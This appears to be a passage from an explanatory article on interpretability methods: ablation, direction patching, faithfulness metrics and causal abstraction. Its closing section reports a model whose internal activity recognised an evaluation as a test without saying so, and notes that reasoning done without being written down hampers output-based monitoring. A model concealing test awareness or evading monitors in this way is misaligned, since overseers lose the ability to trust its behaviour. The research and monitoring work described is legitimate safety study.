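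| Active compensation | a later component contributes little | it begins to support the answer | ablate it after the head, which should lower the logit |

Intermediate doses can show whether active compensation is gradual or works like a switch. A gradual backup should give about half its response when the head's signal falls halfway, while a switch should do nothing until the signal drops below some level. Comparing only the intact and ablated models can't distinguish the two. More than one explanation may apply to the same head. For example, ablating the name movers both weakened the negative name movers and increased the output of some backup heads.

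Researchers who only want to find which heads belong in a circuit may not need to separate each head's own effect from self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so the important ones still stand out when self-repair hides part of their effect. This is less reliable for borderline cases. If a head adds 2.0 and self-repair makes up 90% of the loss when it is ablated, its total effect is 0.2, the same as that of a head that adds 0.2 and has none of its loss made up. A search that keeps only components with a total effect above 0.3 would discard both.

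## Testing directions and circuits in language models

Ablating one head or neuron at a time works badly when many parts carry the same information. Researchers can instead ablate a direction, which removes one piece of information from every unit in a layer that carries it. They can also ablate everything except a proposed circuit to see whether the circuit can perform the task alone.

### Removing a direction

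As before, removing a direction v of length one from a layer's activity x leaves

x − (x·v)v

Suppose a layer has two units with activity x = (2, 1), and a feature lies along v = (0.6, 0.8). The component of x along v is x·v = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting it leaves (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The component at right angles to v is 1 both before and after, so whatever it represents is unchanged.

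Zeroing one unit is cruder because it leaves part of the component along v and changes the component at right angles to v, which was 1. Zeroing the first unit gives (0, 1), with components of 0.8 along v and −0.6 at right angles. Zeroing the second gives (2, 0), with components of 1.2 and 1.6.

The formula sets the feature to zero, so it has the same drawbacks as zero ablation. If x·v averages 1.5 over ordinary text, adding 1.5v to the result is equivalent to mean ablation.

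In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) compared the two approaches in a 125-million-parameter language model. Some of the model's MLP units explicitly compute the logical operations "A and B" or "A and not B" from two quantities between 0 and 1. One of these units, in the first layer, separates common words and punctuation from content words such as names. Ablating it changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats. An increase of 0.001 nats means the probability of the correct next token falls by about a thousandth of its value.

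Oskin then removed the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output. This raised the error 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. Removing a direction that marks sentence boundaries raised it 228 times as much. Oskin concludes that the model uses both features but spreads each over many units, so ablating single units understates how much the features matter.

Larger ablations in the same model also suggest redundancy. Zeroing the logical units one layer at a time produced increases in error that added up to about 3.5 nats, while zeroing them all together raised the error by 5.16 nats. But zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised it by 4.63 nats, so much of the increase from zeroing all the logical units was not specific to them.

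Removing a random direction is a weak control. The layer's output has 768 dimensions, so a random direction holds on average 1/768 of the activity (measured as squared size). Removing a direction that holds a fifth of the activity would take out about 154 times as much, whatever the direction represents. A fairer control would remove an unrelated direction that holds as much activity as the feature does. The location of the damage is better evidence for Oskin's reading. The damage was concentrated where that reading predicts, by a factor of 1.6 at function words for one direction and 4.2 at sentence boundaries for the other.

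### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Researchers can also patch a direction, giving it the value it has on a different input, called the source, and leaving the rest of the activity alone. If p is the component along v, the patched activity is

x + (p_source − p)v

Researchers often find the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching in its value from another input makes the model give the answer that fits that input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can pass this test even though the model does not use it.

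They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that outputs the number it receives. For an input of n, its three hidden units hold (n, 0, n), and its output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit could change the output, but it is dormant because its value is always 0.

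Suppose the input is 1 and the source is 5. The hidden activity is (1, 0, 1) for the input and (5, 0, 5) for the source. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the direction leaves out the third unit, the only one that normally affects the output. The unread first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the dormant second unit passes it to the output.

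The experimenter can expose the illusion by splitting the direction into the part that later layers don't read and the part that they do. Patching the first unit alone has no effect because nothing reads it. Patching the second alone has no effect because it is 0 for both inputs. If the model really uses a direction, patching it should still have an effect after the experimenter removes the part that nothing reads.

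This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 units but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity never reach the rest of the model. In the name task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of a name, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature. They consider the residual stream safer, and the direction they found there for the same information held up under further tests.

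The illusion also affects attempts to edit facts stored in a model. Patching one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small, simple change to a layer's weights. Such an edit can therefore make a model output a new fact by activating a dormant path, even in a layer that never stored the old one. This would explain an earlier finding that edits work about as well in layers that don't seem to store the fact as in layers that do.

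Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that Makelov's group accepts, and that the examples resulted from how the group had trained and tested its directions. The tiny network can also be described differently. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and patching the third unit raises it by 4, so one could say that the first two directions both carry the number and always cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs of real signals that cancel perfectly.

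### When a part does more than the whole

The three effects in the tiny network add up to 4, the same as the effect of patching all three units together. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that this holds approximately in any network, as long as the changes are small enough for the network to respond roughly in proportion. If researchers split a layer's activity into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole layer.

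Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching everything only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. If the second unit's output weight in the tiny network were 3 instead of 2, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 would raise the output by 6, while patching everything would still raise it by 4.

Published results often contain effects of this kind. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate features, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how DAS is trained, so the higher score need not mean that DAS isolates the feature more cleanly than the model itself does. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a direction for pushing the answer further, so DAS favours directions whose effects the rest of the activity would normally offset. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B,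 one learned direction moved the verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When the researchers trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state, which involves no training, next to every learned effect. This check is especially useful because DAS sometimes found an effect where patching the whole state had no significant one. But a direction can pass the check and still be an illusion. In the original tiny network, the misleading direction and the whole state both raised the output by exactly 4.

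### Ablating everything outside a circuit

A circuit is a claim about many components together, so researchers test it by ablating every component outside it. If the circuit is right, the model should still do the task. The researchers who found the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small introduced three criteria for judging a circuit. F(M) is the full model's score on the task, and F(C) is its score when only the circuit C is intact. C∖K is the circuit after ablating a set K of its components, and M∖K is the full model after the same ablation.

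- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every set K of components in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every component c in the circuit, there is some set K for which ablating c as well as K clearly changes the circuit's score.

The OR system, in which either A or B is enough, shows why faithfulness needs to be tested alongside completeness and minimality. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful because it scores 1, like the full system. It isn't complete, because ablating A reduces the circuit's score to 0 while the full system still scores 1 using B. The circuit {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal because ablating A after B reduces the score from 1 to 0, even though ablating A alone changes nothing.

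Testing whether a circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the full model's behavior on its own, takes one measurement. The name-completion circuit kept 87% of the right name's lead over the wrong one. Testing whether a circuit is complete requires removing every subset of its heads from both the circuit and the full model and comparing the effects. This circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets, so the researchers searched for ones likely to expose a gap. They found some whose removal affected the circuit and the full model quite differently, which showed that the circuit was missing part of the mechanism.

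The usual faithfulness score in the name task is

100 × (lead with only the circuit intact) / (lead in the full model)

The score can exceed 100%. For instance, a circuit that leaves out a component that works against the right answer may favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. An average score can also hide large errors. A circuit that scores 50% on half the sentences and 150% on the other half averages 100% without matching the model on any of them.

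### How the ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace their activity with, and which positions in the text to ablate. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same six choices.

Ablating connections is a stricter test than ablating components. If two heads belong to a circuit but the proposed mechanism doesn't connect them, ablating the components outside the circuit leaves the link between the two heads working. The name-completion study described its circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, so signals could still travel along routes that weren't part of the explanation.

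Researchers also choose whether to start from the original sentence or from an altered version that calls for a different answer, so they can run four tests.

| Sentence the model reads | Activity to replace | Replacement comes from | If the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | the circuit | altered sentence | the model loses the answer |
| original | everything else | altered sentence | the model keeps the answer |
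| altered | the circuit | original sentence | the model recovers the answer |
| altered | everything else | original sentence | the model still lacks the answer |

The tests in the second and third rows both check whether the circuit is enough to produce the answer, but they can give different results. Restoring the circuit's activity in the altered sentence lets the original signal spread through connections outside the circuit. Replacing all activity outside the circuit in the original sentence blocks those connections.

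The same circuit also tends to score lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation. One likely reason is that resampling a head in the name task brings in names from another sentence, which can compete with the right answer, while an average over many sentences favours no name. The paper concludes that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, distinguishes between these two kinds of harm. An ablation deletes information that the model needed, but it can also feed later components a value that misleads them, which the paper calls spoofing. Optimal ablation tries to keep only the deletion. It replaces a component's activity with the constant a that does the least damage on average,

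a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(a)]

where L(a) is the error on one input when the component is stuck at a, and E is the average over inputs.

Suppose a component's activity is always +1 or −1, equally often, and later components rely on its sign. Replacing the activity with its average, 0, gives the later components a value they never normally receive, and in this example it produces an error of 3. Fixing the activity at +1 produces no error on half the inputs and an error of 2 on the other half, for an average of 1. Mean ablation would therefore estimate the component's importance as 3, and optimal ablation would estimate it as 1.

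Zero ablation and mean ablation each replace a component's output with a constant, so neither can do less damage than optimal ablation, which uses the least damaging constant. Resample ablation can't do less damage either if the replacement comes from an independent input, because its average damage is an average over many constants. Optimal ablation therefore gives the lowest estimate of importance of the four. It is a good measure of how much the model depends on the information in a component, but it is less suitable for predicting what will happen if the component stops working, as cortex does when it is cooled.

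When researchers use the fitted constants to test a circuit, a high score may partly reflect the fitting. The constants can't carry information about a particular sentence, but they can adjust the conditions in which the circuit works, much as the resistor in Gregory's radio might do for its amplifier. Researchers could measure how much the fitting contributes by giving random circuits of the same size their own fitted constants.

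### A common benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 so researchers could compare methods under the same conditions. It uses four tasks and five models. One competition is for finding circuits, and the other is for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

For circuits, MIB tests each method at many circuit sizes and calculates two averages. The average faithfulness rewards finding the components that help with the task, and the average distance from 100% faithfulness rewards behaving like the full model. If a method's circuits score 60% at one size and 140% at another, their average faithfulness is 100%, but their average distance from 100% is 40 points.

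The best methods for finding circuits either used gradients to estimate the effect of each ablation or learned which parts to keep. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best at locating variables. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary units they were meant to improve on.

The benchmark scores DAS by how often a patch produces the predicted answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that when patching the whole state already produces that answer, this kind of score hides any additional effect of the DAS patch. DAS's win is therefore good evidence that it finds directions that control the model's answers, but weaker evidence that the model uses those directions.

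### Testing an algorithm

A faithful circuit shows where a model does a task but not how. Researchers use causal abstraction to test a proposed algorithm. They match each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, then check whether changing one has the same effect as changing the other.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute a + b first and then add c, or compute b + c first and then add a. Both algorithms always give the same answer, so checking the network's answers cannot show which one it uses. Patching can distinguish them. If the input is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 1, patching a direction from the source should produce (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 if the direction carries a + b, or 1 + (5 + 1) = 7 if it carries b + c. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer.

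This can test the strongest of the four claims, that a part carries out a particular computation, but how well it does so depends heavily on how freely the researchers could search for the direction.

### Many explanations for one network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation of a network. They trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation, which is possible only for networks that small.

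The explanation was not unique at any step. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started from an algorithm instead, more than one algorithm matched the network under causal tests, and a single algorithm could match it in several places.

One circuit can support two interpretations. Suppose a hidden unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts activity above 0.5 as "on" will say the unit computes OR, while one who uses a cut-off of 1.5 will say it computes AND. If the network detects whether exactly one input is 1, it has to distinguish an activity of 1 from both 0 and 2. Neither label fully describes what the unit contributes, because the 0.5 cut-off only separates 1 from 0 and the 1.5 cut-off only separates 1 from 2.

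Larger models may have the same problem, since they contain far more possible circuits. They also do many more tasks, which gives researchers more chances to rule out explanations, but nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a large language model's behavior and count how many remain.

Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on the mapping between them. The definition of causal abstraction allows any mapping, but most studies look for a variable along a direction or a small set of directions.

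The reason is that a sufficiently complicated mapping can run the algorithm itself. If a layer's activity is different for every input, the mapping can recover the input from that activity and work out the desired answer. It can then replace the activity with that of another input for which the network happens to give that answer. In the addition example, it would look up an activity that leads to 12, and the network would pass the test without computing a + b.

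Sutter and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in practice. They used flexible mappings to match language models with random weights to an algorithm for the name task, and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. These untrained models can't complete the sentences, so the high accuracy must have come from fitting the mapping.

### Narrowing down the explanations

The obvious remedy is to restrict the mapping, usually to directions. A rotation of the activity can't do much computing, so success is better evidence about the network. But this restriction assumes that models store variables along directions, and the test will miss any variable stored another way. It also doesn't fully solve the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' remark that even a linear mapping sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy and may partly "learn the task". Running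 the same search on an untrained network gives a useful baseline, because any accuracy it achieves there can't come from something the network learned.

A stricter option is to allow only the network's own units. This is more attractive if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job. It gives the researcher much less freedom to fit the data, since a layer has a few thousand units but infinitely many directions. The researcher regains some of that freedom when a fact depends on many neurons, because they then have to choose a group.

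Researchers can also test a direction on new inputs. A direction fitted on one set of names and sentence patterns should still work on names and patterns not used in the fitting. A mapping that has memorised its examples will fail this test, but one that has learned the task in general may pass, so the test works best combined with a limit on what the mapping can compute.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations may not need to be unique. For many purposes, it may be enough that an explanation predicts what the model will do and lets people change it. Two explanations are then equally good if they make the same predictions about everything a researcher cares about. If their predictions differ, the researcher can run the experiment where they differ, as with the 12 and the 7. Tigges and colleagues judge descriptions of neurons partly by how well the descriptions predict when a neuron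 will fire.

A proposed circuit has to predict the model's behavior in the situations that matter. Two proposed circuits for refusing dangerous requests might lead to the same predictions on every ordinary prompt but different ones on a prompt an attacker designed. Researchers who chose the simpler circuit because both had predicted well so far would miss that difference.

### Where practice stands in 2026

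Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on AI safety. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Complete accounts have proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

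Besides the difficulty of complete accounts, Lindsey gives two other reasons. Demand for explanations of specific incidents is growing, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes it harder to monitor by reading its output.

Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the long-term prospects. He thinks researchers can now study neurons and circuits directly by having many AI agents run experiments to test explanations. He also reports that most neurons have one main job in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if researchers understood most neurons individually, they would still have to choose between explanations of how those neurons work together.

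Anthropic's team has made more progress with tools that translate a model's activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activity pattern in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitoring deployed models, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

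These tools use a far more flexible mapping than a direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, but does not directly reward descriptions for matching what the model is computing. The copy that writes the description is itself a capable language model, so it could add conclusions that the original model never reached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings in other ways, including varying the prompt and using other interpretability methods. Ablation could provide another check. If a model is described as suspecting a test, removing the direction for that suspicion should change its behavior, while removing an unrelated direction of similar strength should not.
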